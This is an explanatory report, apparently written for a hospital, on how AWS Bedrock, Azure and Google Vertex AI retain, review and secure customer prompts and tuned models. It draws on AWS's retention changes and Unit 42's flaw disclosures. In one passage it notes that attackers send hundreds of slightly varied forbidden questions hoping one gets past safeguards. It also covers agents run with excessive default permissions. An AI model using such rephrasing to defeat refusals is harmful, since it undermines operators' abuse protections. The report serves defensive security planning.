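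After deleting a model, the hospital can confirm that it is gone from the list and that requests to it fail, but not that the operator has deleted every backup. If the hospital used its own key, it can destroy the key, which makes any remaining copy encrypted with that key unreadable. It still has to trust that the operator used the key for every copy and that the key service destroyed the key. For Gemini, Google's documentation doesn't make clear whether customers' keys cover tuning.

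End-of-life dates are easy to look up but need careful reading. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a launch date of 1 September 2026, an end of life no earlier than 1 September 2027 and a Legacy period of at least six months. Customers apparently can't tune this model, but AWS could stop accepting tuning jobs for a tunable model with the same dates on 1 March 2027, six months after launch. A published date also can't protect customers from a government order, as users of Claude Fable 5 found in June 2026.

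### How AWS changed a promise about prompts

AWS used to promise that it didn't store Bedrock customers' prompts and answers or share them with developers, and that no human had access to them. This promise helped companies in regulated industries approve the service.

On 9 June 2026, AWS launched Claude Fable 5 on different terms. Customers had to turn on a setting called provider_data_share, which let AWS keep their prompts and answers and share them with Anthropic. AWS told customers that their data "will leave AWS's data and security boundary". Anthropic required 30 days' retention and human review for this model and future ones of similar ability.

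The change applied to customers' prompts and the model's answers. It didn't apply to tuning data, and AWS is not known to have offered Fable 5 for tuning.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping one gets through. Anthropic promised that only a small group of approved reviewers could read flagged conversations, using tools that prevented copying. It also said that data retained through Bedrock would stay in the customer's AWS environment, which seems to conflict with AWS's warning.

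In Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock*, cloud security researcher Chris Farris pointed out the conflict. He suggested that both statements could be true if AWS stored the data and Anthropic's reviewers read it there. Customers would then still control where the data was stored but not who could read it.

Farris's main complaint was that Bedrock was no longer neutral between customers and developers. AWS had also given security teams no warning, and one request from an employee with the right key could change the setting for a whole account. Healthcare customers had a further problem because US law requires hospitals to sign a special agreement with companies that handle patients' records. Some had signed one with AWS but not with Anthropic, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*.

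The criticism of the launch seems fair. But AWS didn't secretly share the data of customers who had done nothing, because Fable 5 wouldn't run until someone turned on the setting. Older models also kept their previous terms. A customer could still have been surprised if it had assumed that AWS's general description of Bedrock would apply to every future model.

InfoQ reported that Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw Fable 5 for all users three days after the launch, citing a US export-control directive. The model later returned. By 7 September, AWS (2026) had introduced a different condition, aws_review, under which AWS keeps the data and its own staff carry out the review. AWS said it didn't share the data with the developer.

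AWS now requires this setting for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days. It says that sharing content with developers "is not supported today", so this could change again. Customers who turned on provider_data_share in June may still have it on. That setting currently shares nothing, but it records a broader permission than they need. They should switch to aws_review, as AWS recommends.

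AWS isn't consistent about how much its staff may read. Its abuse detection rules limit human review to traffic that an automated system has flagged, but its data retention page allows review of any request to these models. The hospital should plan for the possibility that staff will review any of its requests.

The hospital can query the setting for its account and for each project, but must do so separately in every Region. It can also create a rule for the whole organisation that forbids any setting except zero retention. AWS then refuses requests to models that require retention. Claude Opus 4.8 still works, because AWS doesn't retain its prompts and answers under any setting. These checks show what the hospital has authorised, but don't let it search AWS's storage for a copy.

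Some customers can use the newest models without AWS keeping their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a scheme that stores the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the scheme entered public beta in November. Eligible Bedrock customers have zero retention until 31 December 2026. After that, AWS plans to keep all their traffic for up to 30 days, and it also plans to let them use their own storage and keys. A hospital that qualifies should ask whether these options will be ready by 1 January, and who will be able to read the stored prompts.

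### Microsoft's review of flagged prompts

When Microsoft's monitoring software detects signs of abuse on Azure, it may select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review. By default, other software, including AI models, reviews the sample, and Microsoft adds human reviewers where necessary. The human reviewers can read only conversations that the system has flagged or that belong to a suspicious pattern. AWS's rule for Fable is broader, because it requires every conversation to be kept.

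The reviewers are Microsoft employees who need a manager's approval for access and must use specially secured computers. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also located there. These limits would help the German hospital, but they don't prevent a reviewer from seeing a patient's details. A letter about an overdose or a sexual assault might trigger the monitoring even though the doctor has done nothing wrong. If the tuned model's answer repeats an old letter, the reviewer could also see another patient's details.

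Customers with a dedicated Microsoft account team can apply to turn off this storage and human review. After approval, the hospital can check the "ContentLogging" property in its resource's settings. A value of "false" means storage for abuse monitoring is off. If the property is missing, storage is still on. Automated checks may continue, and if they find signs of serious abuse, Microsoft can restrict access or ask the customer to accept human review again.

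The "false" value is useful evidence for the hospital's own auditors, but it comes from the same company that made the promise. It also covers only abuse monitoring. Microsoft's optional features for storing conversations keep their own copies, so the hospital needs to check those features separately.

### Flaws in Google's Vertex AI

*ModeLeak* (2024), by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, shows how a promise of sole use can fail without anyone intending to break it. It describes two flaws the team found in Vertex AI, the platform where customers tuned Gemini. One gave certain training jobs access to all the stored data in a customer's project, which for the hospital would have included the file of letters. The other let a malicious model copy every other model deployed in the same project.

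The copied files included adapters for tuned language models, even though Google's console didn't allow customers to export those models. The researchers took them from their own test project, not from other customers, and didn't report obtaining the base weights. This gives some independent support to Google's statement that it stores adapters separately. Google fixed both flaws.

Unit 42 reported two more problems in 2026. Its *Double Agents* found that AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks) ran on the platform with very broad default permissions. An attacker who controlled an agent could read every storage bucket in the customer's project. Google clarified its documentation and advised customers to replace the default identity with one that has only the permissions the agent needs. A hospital that accepts the defaults could therefore still give an agent far more access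 than it needs.

Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* describes a flaw in Google's software kit for Python. The flaw could have let an outsider tamper with a model while a customer was uploading it, then read other models in the project that Google ran for that customer. In its test, Unit 42 read a complete model with its trained weights. Google finished fixing the flaw on 15 April 2026, in version 1.148.0. The flaw affected customers who uploaded their own models, so tuning Gemini shouldn't have triggered it, but a tuned Gemini model deployed alongside an uploaded one might have been exposed.

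Google has also reported failures itself. In September 2025, its platform sent a limited number of answers to the wrong recipients, according to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins*. The fault affected Claude and other companies' models but not Gemini. In December 2024, Google disclosed another flaw that could have let someone inside a customer's network perimeter use requests to Gemini to smuggle data out. The hospital could have lost data this way even after turning on the perimeter and confirming the setting.

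This record doesn't show that Google's service is less secure than AWS's or Microsoft's. Much of it comes from one team that studied Vertex AI closely, and Google publishes its own bulletins. A shorter list for another operator might only mean that fewer people have looked or that the operator has disclosed less.

### Permissions, keys and separate projects

The hospital's own mistakes may be a bigger danger than a broken promise. Anthropic says some recent misuse of AI models involved credentials stolen from business customers. Someone with a doctor's login could collect whatever the tuned model repeats, and the operator might mistake this for normal use.

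On Google Cloud, the hospital can limit the damage by giving its tuned model its own project. That project shouldn't contain models from public collections, experimental agents or unrelated patient files, because the flaws Unit 42 found all let a problem in one part of a project spread to others. The tuning job should run under its own service account, with access only to the training bucket. On AWS and Azure, a separate account or subscription serves much the same purpose, as long as staff can't copy the tuned model into a less protected one.

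Few people need to train the model, but many more may need to use it. Suppose three engineers prepare the file of training examples and 40 doctors use the finished model to write letters. Only the engineers need access to the file, and they may not need access to the model. Limiting how many letters each doctor can request per hour would slow down a thief who had stolen a login.

Someone outside the engineering team should manage the key, so that no engineer can both copy the model and change who may decrypt it. If that person deletes the key by mistake, the model could become permanently unusable.

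The hospital should store its logs in a separate account where an intruder can't erase them, and set alerts for new copies of the model, changes to the key and changes to data retention. On Bedrock, the alerts must also cover the newer Mantle interface. Securosis found that Mantle records events under a different name, so a monitoring tool set up for the older interface could miss a change to the retention setting.

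If the hospital can't anonymize the letters well enough to make a leak tolerable, it shouldn't tune a model on them. It could instead give Claude Opus 4.8 written instructions and invented sample letters, though the drafts may be slightly worse. The hospital would still have to send each patient's notes to AWS and trust its promise not to keep them, but it would have no tuned model that could repeat one patient's history to someone asking about another.
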